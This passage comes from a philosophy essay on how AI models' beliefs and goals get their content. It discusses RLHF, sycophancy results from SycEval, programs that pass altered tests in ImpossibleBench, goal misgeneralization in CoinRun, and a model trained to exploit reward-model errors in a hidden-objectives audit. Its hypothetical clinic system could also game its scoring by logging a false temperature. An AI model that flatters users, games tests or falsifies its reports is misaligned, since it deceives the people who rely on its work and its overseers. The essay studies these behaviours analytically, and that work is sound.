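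This fits a prediction in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) that feedback based on people's preferences should make an answer suit the conversation better before it makes the answer more responsive to the facts. Reynolds offers the prediction as a way to test a theory but does not measure whether it holds. The judges in the experiment were also short of time, and raters who could look things up might have rewarded the truth more often, as in the lower rows of the table.

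In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured how easily a user's disagreement changes a model's answers. They asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers. The objections moved a model from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5%. The changes from right to wrong look like approval-seeking, but the changes from wrong to right could equally be good use of a correction. Neither result shows what the model's states are about, because a model that gives up a correct answer may still carry the correct information inside, just as a person who flatters an employer may know the truth.

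### Contact that belongs to the raters

Cojocariu thinks that feedback training would not connect a model to the world even if the raters were never wrong. Cojocariu accepts that training is real selection and that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy. But a rater compares text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number from her. A frog that represents a fly is also the one that goes hungry if it misses. In RLHF, training changes the model, but the raters have the experience of the world that makes their standards worth applying. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from them. On this view, teleosemantics always applied only to systems whose selection involves contact with what they represent, but nobody needed to say so while the examples were frogs, bees and bacteria.

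People borrow in this way too. A child learns which mushrooms are deadly from adults who correct her, not by eating them. Her belief that death caps are deadly is about death caps, even though every correction came from other people. Cojocariu prefers the example of "hot", which a child can learn by being burned, and holds that a learner must begin with encounters of this kind before words can refer to anything. This is close to Harnad's demand for directly grounded words. It may be right about how children learn, but it does not explain why a correction that depends on another person's judgement cannot be about mushrooms.

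Cojocariu also imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" to mean a deadly vacuum, and the meanings of "heavy" and "light" shift with the weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until developers train it on what the settlers write. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The comparison does not quite support the conclusion, because a map of Earth is still about Earth when it is on Mars. The model's advice is dangerous because "outside" refers to a place and the model is wrong about what is there.

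The Martian model has no way to find out that it is wrong. Reynolds distinguishes this from a lack of content. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a laboratory instrument or from a model that has learned what such reports look like. But the laboratory can catch mistakes using calibration records and standard samples, and a model working from text alone has nothing comparable. A trained model may benefit from corrections people made long ago and still be unable to detect a new error. So Cojocariu's example shows a serious weakness in models that learn only from text, but it doesn't show that their states lack content.

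### Scores that no person gives

Developers can avoid the raters' mistakes where software can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that has to pass tests. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task, and each program scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average score is 0.25, so those two are each 0.75 above average and the other six are each 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful programs more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely, in proportion to these differences.

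This method became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained its model R1. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with automatic scoring straight after pretraining, using no human ratings. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek still used a reward model based on preferences to train R1 for qualities that no program could check, such as helpfulness. Other leading developers now combine the two methods in much the same way.

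Automatic scoring depends on what happens when a program runs, so a program that crashes scores 0 even if every programmer expected it to work. This fits badly with the view that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. Suppose a model has a state that tracks whether a loop will stop before it runs off the end of a list. Training keeps that state because of how loops behave when a machine runs them. This is better evidence for a world-involving function than anything in human ratings, although the function concerns the behaviour of computer programs and not the temperature of vials.

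People still decide what to test. Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a refrigerator's log and raises an alarm if the temperature stayed above 8 °C for more than 30 minutes. The developer supplies five logs, and in every log that goes above 8 °C, the temperature stays there for at least an hour. A program that raises the alarm at any reading above 8 °C passes all five tests. If the model has seen the five right answers, a program that merely stores them passes too. A correct program scores no higher, so selection by these tests gives no state of the model the function of tracking the 30 minutes. The first program would fail on an added log in which the temperature exceeds 8 °C for only ten minutes, and hiding that log and its answer from the model would prevent it from storing the answer.

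Automatic scoring can also reintroduce the raters' mistakes. If the people who think freezing is harmless write an answer key for the 1,000 questions, a program that marks answers against the key will award the same 900 and 1,000 points without checking any facts.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models satisfy tests at the expense of the task. It alters the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a program can pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of tasks, each with a single expected result changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some of these passes may be reasonable guesses, since a programmer who finds that a test disagrees with the instructions might suspect the instructions are wrong. That reasoning does not justify a program that recognises the altered test and returns the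 expected value for that case alone.

A model can also run tests while it works, read the error message and revise its code. Reynolds counts this as a live correction because a new mistake can change what the system produces next. The correction belongs to the model together with the computer that runs the tests. A model that writes its code in one attempt does not have it, even if the code works. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open what has the content in such a system, which could be the trained model, its temporary state during the task, or the whole loop of writing and testing.

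They also raise the possibility that training selects for features that no human concept matches. A state that helped a model pass thousands of tests might track some mixture of what the instructions ask for and what test writers usually remember to check, rather than the task itself or any particular test. On the five refrigerator logs, such a state would work as well as one about the 30 minutes, and the phrase "temperature too high for too long" would describe it only roughly.

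## How a goal, as distinct from a belief, gets its content

A state that tracks whether a refrigerator has been too warm for too long is descriptive. It may help the clinic's system detect a problem, but it does not give the system the goal of solving it. Most of the theories discussed so far concern descriptive states. Ward notes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) that philosophers have largely studied descriptive content, although neuroscientists and psychologists also attribute content to states that shape what a system does, such as motor commands.

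These theories need changes before they apply to goals. If a state were about whatever it correlates with, the goal of cooling the vials would often be about warm vials rather than cold ones, because it has most influence when the vials are warm. The teleosemantic account of error doesn't fit either. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is wrong if it occurs when there is no food. But the goal of cooling the vials isn't wrong when they are not yet cold, which is when it is most useful.

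The causal-historical theory has a different gap. It can explain why "vaccines" refers to vaccines in both the log entry "The vaccines are cold" and the instruction "Keep the vaccines cold", but not why warm vials make the log entry false and only leave the instruction unfulfilled.

### States that have the job of bringing something about

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, a shopper needs to change the contents of the bag, while someone taking inventory needs to change the list. The two lists can contain the same words, so the difference must lie in what each list is for.

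Millikan defines a directive state as one that has the function of guiding its user to bring about the state's satisfaction condition. A descriptive state can help its user in the normal way only if what it represents is the case, but it doesn't have to bring that about. Someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet will help them stay dry only if the umbrella is there. Their desire to stay dry helps by getting them to fetch it.

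Desires can have the function of being fulfilled even though people never fulfil most of them and cannot fulfil some, such as the desire to square the circle. A function can go unfulfilled nearly every time, as with sperm, few of which ever fertilise an egg. Millikan argues that the systems that form desires have survived because they sometimes produced desires worth fulfilling and then led to their fulfilment. A completely new desire, such as the desire to climb Mount Everest backward, gets its function from these systems, much as a chameleon's new colour gets its function from the mechanism that produced it.

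Some states describe and direct at once. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call is directive because its function is to bring them to the food. It is also descriptive because coming to the call can nourish them only if food is there. Millikan thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because an animal with separate beliefs and desires must combine them before it can act, while the chicks need only respond to the call. A simple refrigerator alarm that switches on a backup cooler would work similarly.

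The hen's call has two contents, one for each function. Millikan concludes that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude". On this view, a state's content depends on which function it has, so one cannot work out what the state is about before asking whether it is a belief or a goal.

Papineau also begins with function, but he gives desires priority over beliefs. In his view, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect the desire has the function of producing, and a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that actions based on the belief fulfil the desires behind them. So what a system's descriptive states are about depends partly on its goals. If the clinic's system had the goal of low thermometer readings, a state that matched the readings would be enough for success, but if its goal were cold vials, the same state would have to match the temperature of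 the vials.

As with the frog's signal, natural selection favoured the desire for food because of a chain of effects, from eating to having young. On Papineau's idea of a specific job, the desire is probably about eating, since the digestive system does the rest. A language model has no separate organs with obvious jobs, so it is harder to say which of a goal's effects the goal is about.

Shea distinguishes directive from descriptive states by how they help a system perform its task functions. A descriptive state helps by matching a condition, and a directive state helps by bringing one about. In his example of a vehicle, the register *r* contributes to success by matching the vehicle's position, and the signal that sets the velocity contributes by making the vehicle move at that velocity. This account works well for motor commands, whose effects follow almost at once. The goal of keeping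 vials cold may take hours to fulfil and depend on several people, so there are many more effects that could be its content.

### Desire and reward

Dretske based his account of desire on learning. A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it more often, but food has much less effect on a rat that has just eaten. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identified the desire for food with the internal state that makes food reinforcing, that is, able to strengthen the behaviour that led to it. On his account, such a desire is for whatever the state makes reinforcing. He treated other desires as derived from these, as when the rat wants to reach a corner of its cage only because the lever is there.

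It can be difficult to tell which feature of an outcome reinforces a behavior. Rats will also press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value. They may have wanted something sweet, or they may have wanted food and been misled by the taste. The same problem arises in training a model, where a high score may follow an answer that is true, convincing or both.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder identified desires with states of the brain's reward system. According to Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, Schroeder held that to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, using one's capacity to represent it. For example, a woman has an intrinsic desire for her father to be happy if her brain treats her representation that he is happy as a reward signal. On Schroeder's account, stronger desires generally produce stronger reward signals,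 which have more effect on the parts of the brain that control movement.

On this theory, desires get their content from the same capacity to represent things that beliefs use. An account of descriptive content would therefore settle much of what a desire is about. Millikan disagrees, holding that content depends on whether a state describes or directs. If a system's reward signal depends on a state that represents thermometer readings, then on this theory the system desires certain readings, whatever else its behaviour brings about.

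Schroeder restricted the theory to things people want for their own sake. Haas would extend it to things people want as a means. Grinding coffee beans is not rewarding in itself, but it has expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee. On Haas's theory, an organism desires whatever it assigns reward or expected value to, whether or not it is aware of doing so. Butlin has a different objection. According to the PhilPeople abstract of his 2017 paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, he argues that a theory of desire should distinguish desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and that his own account does this better than Schroeder's.

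Dretske's and Schroeder's theories fit animals better than they fit the clinic's system. Animals keep learning from rewards, but the system's weights no longer change, so cold vials cannot reinforce anything in them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether a language agent could have desires if desires must be connected to reward learning. Even during training, a reward model or an automatic check usually calculates the score outside the network. One could treat the network and whatever calculates the score as a single system with desires, but the clinic runs only the network. A system like the clinic's might lack desires in Schroeder's sense and still have a directive state in Millikan's.

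### Functions without goals

A heart has a function but no goal, and Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, the image classifier whose internal patterns meet Dretske's conditions. AlexNet learns from labelled pictures, so each correction specifies the right output for the picture it has just received. Its outputs also have no effect on which picture comes next, so there is never a reason for it to produce one output in order to make a better one possible later.

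In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives a reward for what it does but no information about what it ought to have done. What it does also affects the situation it faces next. It may therefore have to give up a small reward now to reach a larger one later. Many systems learn to do this by calculating a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action it currently rates highest there. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the result is positive, things are going better than the system estimated, so it raises Q(s,a).

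Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, but Tuesday's gives only 60%. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to see how good Monday's forecast was. A temporal-difference method would instead lower Monday's estimate on Tuesday, because the later forecast is probably better.

Suppose a system is in charge of a refrigerator whose door is ajar. It can write "all well" in the log, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or call a nurse, which earns nothing. When the nurse arrives, the system can ask her to shut the door, which earns 10 points and ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each update add half of the temporal-difference error to the old estimate.

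On the first run, the system happens to call the nurse. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for calling her does not change. It then asks her to shut the door. This earns 10 points and ends the run, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for asking rises to 5. On the second run, calling the nurse still earns nothing, but it now leads to a situation where the best action has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for calling rises to 2.25.

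| Run | Error for calling the nurse | New estimate for calling | Error for asking her to shut the door | New estimate for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Writing "all well" is never worth more than 1 point, so after two runs the system rates calling the nurse higher, although calling has never earned a point and nobody has labelled it the right action. With more runs, the estimate for calling approaches 9.

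Butlin calls actions of this kind instrumental, and holds that a system has goals only if it has learned to act this way. The learning has to take account of how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and promote reward over a whole run. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze has no goals on this account, because it has learned nothing. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't have goals either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

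The learning need not use the temporal-difference error. In Monte Carlo control, a system records the total reward that follows each action over many complete runs, then chooses the actions with the highest average total. Other systems learn what each action leads to and search ahead for the best sequence. Butlin counts all these systems as agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also argues that it is reasonable to describe those that search ahead as acting for reasons.

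However, nothing in the refrigerator example clearly represents the system's goal. After three runs, the estimate for calling the nurse is 4.5. This could be a description of what calling is worth, in which case it is too low, or it could be more like an instruction to call. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, points out that philosophers do not know what determines which of these contents a state has. The estimate is not about a shut door or cold vials on either reading. Butlin's later account attributes the goal to the whole system, and he does not intend it to explain what it is to have a goal in mind. The account helps establish whether a system has goals but leaves much of their content open.

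### Pretraining, feedback and imitation

Butlin denies that purely pretrained language models have goals. In pretraining, the model's guess has no effect on the text it sees next, so it cannot learn to write one word for the sake of a later one. People normally use such models to write long passages, where each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, but the model did not learn to take advantage of this. It might learn to consider which words could come later, but if it did so only to predict the next word better, Butlin would still not count it as an agent.

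He does think pretraining provides something an agent could use. A model trained on dialogue may be good at predicting how a person would reply to each thing it could write. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its words accordingly, it would be acting instrumentally.

Butlin gave no verdict in 2022 on models with feedback training, but his 2024 work gives a qualified yes, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* Feedback training makes a model sensitive to how each token contributes to a good answer. But developers usually score the answer to each prompt separately, so the model does not learn how one answer affects the rest of a conversation.

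The qualification matters because it is unclear what counts as a single output. If each token is an output, the model's choices change its later inputs, as Butlin requires. If the whole answer is one output, the model is more like the system with the slot machines, since it receives a prompt, makes one choice and gets a score. For instance, the model might do best to ask the clinic's manager which vaccine froze before it gives advice. A model scored on each reply separately will learn to ask only if the raters like the question itself, whereas one scored at the end of the conversation can learn to ask because the manager's answer leads to better advice.

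Developers now also train models on long tasks in which the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model receives a score only at the end. This training clearly meets Butlin's condition. It is closer to Monte Carlo control than to the temporal-difference example, because the final score strengthens or weakens the whole series of steps.

Suppose a developer records what the refrigerator system does after its training and makes a list of correct actions, which are to call the nurse when the door is ajar and to ask her to shut it when she arrives. The developer then trains a second network on the list, just as AlexNet was trained on labelled pictures. The two systems now behave alike, but Butlin holds, surprisingly, that only the original has a goal. Calling the nurse is on the list because it leads to a reward, but the second network learned from the list rather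 than from the reward.

The original has stopped learning too, but Butlin holds that its actions still result from the right kind of learning, so it differs from the imitator only in its history. He likewise accepts that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

This is hard to accept when the copying is deliberate. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models to imitate text written by R1 and released them without any reinforcement learning of their own. On Butlin's account, R1 could have goals that these models lack, even where they solve problems in the same way. Teleosemantics does not require this distinction. A copied way of acting can have a function because of what it achieved for those who had it first, as with habits that children pick up from their parents. DeepSeek copied R1's answers because they were successful. The best defence of Butlin's verdict is that imitation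 copies the outputs but not necessarily the states that produced them, so a smaller model may have learned the right steps without any state whose function is to bring about the result.

Pretraining is also partly imitation of goal-directed behaviour, because people write with goals in mind. A pretrained model can continue a nurse's message about a warm refrigerator in a way that would help save the vaccines inside, but on Butlin's account that goal belongs to the nurse.

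### Goals in the weights, in a prompt and in a memory

People use "a model's goal" to mean several things. One is a disposition that training has instilled and that the model brings to every task. If feedback training had left the clinic's system with a tendency to seek its users' approval, the system would have that tendency whatever the manager asked it to do. Such a goal may not be written down anywhere. Its content has to come from what training selected the disposition to achieve, or from the states that guide it.

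When a manager writes "keep the vaccines cold" in a prompt, the words already have their content, but the goal is still the manager's. A model could read the sentence and do nothing about it. The instruction becomes a goal of the system only if something in the model responds to it by guiding the system towards fulfilling it.

Millikan's account of new desires suggests how this could happen. If feedback training rewarded the model for doing what many different prompts asked, the model may have acquired a mechanism whose function is to turn instructions into states that lead to their fulfilment. A new instruction would then produce a state with its own function, even if no prompt in training had mentioned this refrigerator. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a state that encodes the next programming job in a prompt, which is the sort of state such a mechanism might produce. The proposal requires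 that training rewarded the model for fulfilling instructions, not merely for seeming to.

A goal can also be a sentence in the memory of a language agent. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program adds observations to the agent's memory and has a language model pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and included their suggestions in its plans.

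Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has desires on most leading theories of desire. Theories that attribute goals on the basis of behaviour alone could support this conclusion without any appeal to the agent's memory. Other theories require an inner representation with the right content and effects. Following Jerry Fodor, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for states that can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, and that cause behaviour in roughly the way people expect of beliefs and desires. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet these conditions, and the two philosophers write that the agent's "language of thought" is English.

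A goal's content is unusually easy to explain when the goal is stored as a sentence. Suppose the memory of a clinic's AI system contains the sentence "You want the vaccines to stay cold". The history of the word "vaccines" could connect the goal to vaccines, and the surrounding program would give the sentence its directive role by including it whenever the model makes a plan. But the sentence directs the agent only if the model uses it as a goal. The model could instead treat it as part of a story and write whatever usually happens next.

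Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to rule out puppets. A marionette may move as if it had desires, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain what it does. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* argues that language agents meet this condition because no designer has beliefs about each of their outputs. That conclusion would change if the language model inside the agent had its own beliefs and desires about what the agent should do. The agent would then be more like a marionette, and the goals in the model's weights would matter more than the sentence in the agent's memory.

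### Butlin's reply about desire

In his 2024 reply, Butlin accepts that the characters in Smallville are agents, because their memories and explicit goals allow them to learn which actions are useful. He also accepts that they represent their goals, unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for having a desire.

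Butlin's main example is Radioman, whom the philosopher Warren Quinn invented in 1993. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds off. He does not want to listen to anything and sees no value in having the radios on. The state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Butlin thinks a real desire plays a richer part in a person's life, and he suggests two further conditions.

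One requirement is that the agent use the goal in practical reasoning, so that choosing an action that does not serve the goal counts as a failure. Suppose the clinic's agent must respond to a warm refrigerator at 3 a.m. A model that only predicts text might continue with a tired night clerk who forgets to call anyone. This could be an excellent prediction, but it would not protect the vaccines. Butlin thinks it is an open question whether training has given language models the function of choosing actions that serve a stated goal.

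He also requires an agent to acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. In people, frustration can weaken a desire that conflicts with others, and reflection can strengthen or suppress one. The Smallville agents' goals do not develop this way, because the designers wrote them. The agents reflect on their memories but not on whether to keep their goals.

Unlike the condition about coherence, the condition about practical reasoning bears directly on whether the sentence in memory is a directive state at all. Radioman's state is fulfilled when the radios are on, even if he has no reason to want them on. Similarly, the clinic's agent could have a goal about vaccines without the kind of desire whose frustration would be bad for it. Butlin disagrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly about that kind of desire, because they want to know whether an AI system can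 have wellbeing.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should not assume language agents can sustain coherent goals, since memory and tools do not remove the unpredictability of their underlying models. An agent might read "keep the vaccines cold" every hour and still end up rewriting the log instead. This would be a good reason not to rely on the agent, but not a reason to think the sentence lacks content.

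### The form of a goal and its meaning

A sentence and a set of rewards can express the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this with two sentences that describe the same event in different words. In reinforcement learning, they treat rewards as the form of a goal and a ranking of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) as its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling both rewards in the refrigerator example would leave the system with the same preference for calling the nurse.

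Goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to eat out less. Wanting to cook at home more means nearly the same thing, but it is easier to plan for, because the person can start by choosing a dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

A small change in the form of a reward can also accidentally change its meaning. Suppose a developer adds a point each time the refrigerator gets a degree colder. The system could earn any number of points by repeatedly letting the refrigerator warm up and cooling it again. If the system also loses a point for each degree of warming, the gains and losses cancel out. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that identifies the form such extra rewards must have to guarantee that they don't change the best policy.

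Some goals are easy to write as a sentence but impossible to express in the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the present situation. Abel and Ho report a general proof of this. For example, suppose a system checks a refrigerator every morning and evening with thermometer A or B, and its goal is to use the same thermometer both times. Only the policies AA and BB are acceptable.

Let *m* stand for the reward in the morning and *e* for the reward in the evening. The two acceptable policies together earn

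(*m*_A + *e*_A) + (*m*_B + *e*_B)

and the two unacceptable policies together earn

(*m*_A + *e*_B) + (*m*_B + *e*_A)

These sums are equal whatever the four rewards are, so AA and BB cannot both earn more than AB and BA. This holds even if the evening rewards are discounted. The reward could express the goal if the evening's situation included a record of which thermometer the system used in the morning. So a goal in an agent's memory can have content that a given set of rewards cannot express.

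Two goals can have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense but different content. If the clinic's thermometer could never fail, every policy that kept the vials cold would also keep the readings low. The goals "keep the vials cold" and "keep the readings low" would then rank all policies alike, and so have the same meaning, although one is about vials and the other about readings. If the thermometer can stick, the two goals rank some policies differently, because checking the vials with a second thermometer helps keep them cold but does not help keep the readings low.

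## When training and language assign a goal different objects

Suppose the clinic's system keeps the sentence "Keep the vaccines cold" in its memory, and its developer trained it for the job on a hundred test refrigerators. Every hour the system wrote a log entry, and a program gave it a point if the entry reported a temperature between 2 and 8 °C. Nobody measured the vials' temperature. The word "cold" still refers to a temperature, because people have long used it that way. But training strengthened whatever led to entries that earned points, which could be cooling the vials or just writing "5 °C" every hour.

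The causal-historical theory and teleosemantics therefore give this goal different objects. Whether they disagree in other cases depends on what earned the points.

| What earned points in training | Object of the stored sentence, on the causal-historical theory | Object of the state that guides the system, on teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|
| A technician's measurements of the vials | The vials' temperature | The vials' temperature |
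| Readings from a thermometer that never failed | The vials' temperature | The vials' temperature or the readings |
| Readings from a thermometer that sometimes stuck | The vials' temperature | The readings |
| Log entries, whatever the temperature | The vials' temperature | The log entries |
| Doing what many instructions asked, none of them about refrigerators | The vials' temperature | The vials' temperature |

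The entries in the causal-historical column are all the same, because no scoring rule affects what people have used "cold" for. Two entries in the teleosemantic column are less certain. Shea's rule against indirect correlations, applied strictly, would change the first entry to the technician's figures. The table is based on the assumption that this goes too far, as it did for the pupil's beliefs about chemistry. The last entry depends on the assumption that Millikan's account of new desires extends to instructions.

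### Whether one theory takes priority

The disagreement may be only apparent, because the causal-historical theory describes a sentence in a file and teleosemantics describes a pattern of activity in the network that reads the file. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a "more modular" theory of content, in which different components get their content from different histories and roles. For example, a shop assistant may have instructions to keep customers happy and get a bonus for every five-star feedback form. If she learns to pursue five-star forms, her habit is about forms even though the instruction is still about happiness.

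The two are harder to separate if the stored sentence itself drives the system's plans. Its words refer to vaccines, but its function in this system is to produce log entries. If the log reads 5 °C while the vials are warm, one could say that the system has achieved its goal in one respect and not in another. Millikan allows a hen's food call two contents, but one describes and the other directs, so they never compete. The stored sentence would have two directive contents, which would compete whenever the log didn't match the temperature of the vials. A goal with two such contents is not incoherent, but it leaves open what would count as achieving it.

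The best reason to give training priority is that a goal should explain what a system does, and the sentence explains this only through the network's response to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory also supports this priority, because it requires both information and selection. Human writing can supply information about the vials, so the system's states could be about them, but a state that survived only because it produced log entries is not about the vials.

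A nurse can want the vaccines to be cold even if her inspectors only ever read her log, which complicates this argument. We would believe she wanted this if she checked the vials on hearing that the thermometer had stuck. Similarly, if the system asks someone to check the vials, although such requests never earned it a point on the test refrigerators, it is probably responding to what the instruction means. Earlier training on many other instructions could explain why. In that case the instruction's words determine the goal's object, but only because training gave the system the function of following instructions, so selection is the more basic of the two mechanisms here.

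### A coin at the right-hand end

An experiment with a simple computer game separates what training rewarded from what a system learned to pursue. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play from the pixels on the screen. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. Training covered 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

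The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), compared an agent trained in the same way with a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%, so the agent collected most of its coins by chance. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

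The causal-historical theory is hard to apply here, because the agent received no words, and "coin" is the researchers' word. On Cappelen and Dever's version, in which training replaces the original naming, the agent's goal could be about coins because the points were for coins. But every coin in training was also at the right-hand end, so Ostertag's objection about water and oxygen could be raised here too.

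Teleosemanticists could disagree about this case, as they do about the frog. Moving right was useful only because it led to the coin, and reaching the wall would have earned nothing if the researchers had removed the coin. A theory based on benefit, like Millikan's, could therefore count getting the coin as the goal. On that view, an agent that runs past a coin would be failing at its own goal. Neander would instead ask what the network had become sensitive to, and there is little sign that it was sensitive to coins.

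Papineau's idea of a specific job, on which the frog's task ends when it makes the catch, offers a better answer than either. A state that moves the character right has done its job when the character moves right, even though training strengthened the state because moving right led to coins. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. On this reading, the agent's directive state is about moving right, which explains what the agent does when somebody moves the coin.

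Another of their games supports this reading. An agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had first collected keys as a means of opening chests, but it kept collecting them when the extra keys were of no use.

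### What the behaviour can and cannot settle

One could object that running right is a habit, not a goal. In a standard test that Abel and Ho describe, experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence that it represents the water as its goal. The CoinRun agent fails this test for coins, but it finds its way through levels it has never seen, which a fixed series of movements could not do.

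Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference on a simpler task, with a simulated agent moving around a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square, and how probable if it were following fixed rules about whatever was in front of it. When the agent went reliably to the square where the target used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. When it wandered at random from a new starting point, the probability was 0.0674.

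To infer which goal an agent has, they use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given an agent's path, depends on how well the goal predicts the path and on how likely the goal was to begin with. If two goals predict a path equally well, seeing the path doesn't change their relative probability. When the coin is always at the right-hand end of a training level, "get the coin" and "move right" predict the same path, so even a million such levels provide no evidence for one goal over the other. Moving the coin can provide that evidence because the two goals then predict different paths.

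This method assigns goals by prediction, as Lederman and Mahowald do, rather than by history. For a teleosemanticist, training cannot have selected what the agent did afterward, so that behavior can only be evidence of which states training left in the agent.

The evidence can also support more than one content. During training, one part of the network, the actor, chose moves while another, the critic, estimated future points. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just in front of the wall, but the actor kept the character moving through the wall all 114 times the character reached it.

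The critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor moved right. On Haas's theory, which ties desire to expected value, the agent would want to be at the wall even as it ran away from it. Millikan's theory fits better because it places the directive state in whatever guides action. The two contents belong to different parts of this system, which is easier to accept than one goal with two objects.

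Adding variety to training changes the result, though how much variety it takes differs from game to game. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large. The agent still relied partly on the corner even though some of its training distinguished the cheese from it. To establish what a state is about, one therefore has to know both what earned points and which features the network picked up.

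In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although training had rewarded colour and shape equally. If the goal's content included everything that mattered in training, as Agar proposed for the frog, the goal would be a yellow line, and neither object would fulfil it.

### Aims learned from documents

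Language models can also learn about an aim from text. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) first trained a model on documents describing errors in reward models, the networks that score answers in feedback training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about.

The rewards alone do not explain this, because they would equally well explain a set of separate habits, one for each rewarded error. The documents connected the rewarded errors to the rest by attributing them all to reward models. This had part of the effect that moving the coin has in CoinRun, because it gave the model a way to treat its rewarded answers as instances of something more general.

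On the causal-historical theory, "reward model" in those documents refers to reward models even if what the documents say about them is false, just as Luke's sentence was about Peano. The aim would then be to please reward models, and false documents would only make the model bad at it. Teleosemantics allows that the aim might instead be to do what the documents describe, because in training this led to the same answers as doing what reward models like. Researchers could try to separate the two aims by giving the model good evidence that the documents were wrong. Its aim would more plausibly be about reward models if it then dropped the listed tricks and looked for new ones, and about the behaviour described if it kept using the listed ones.

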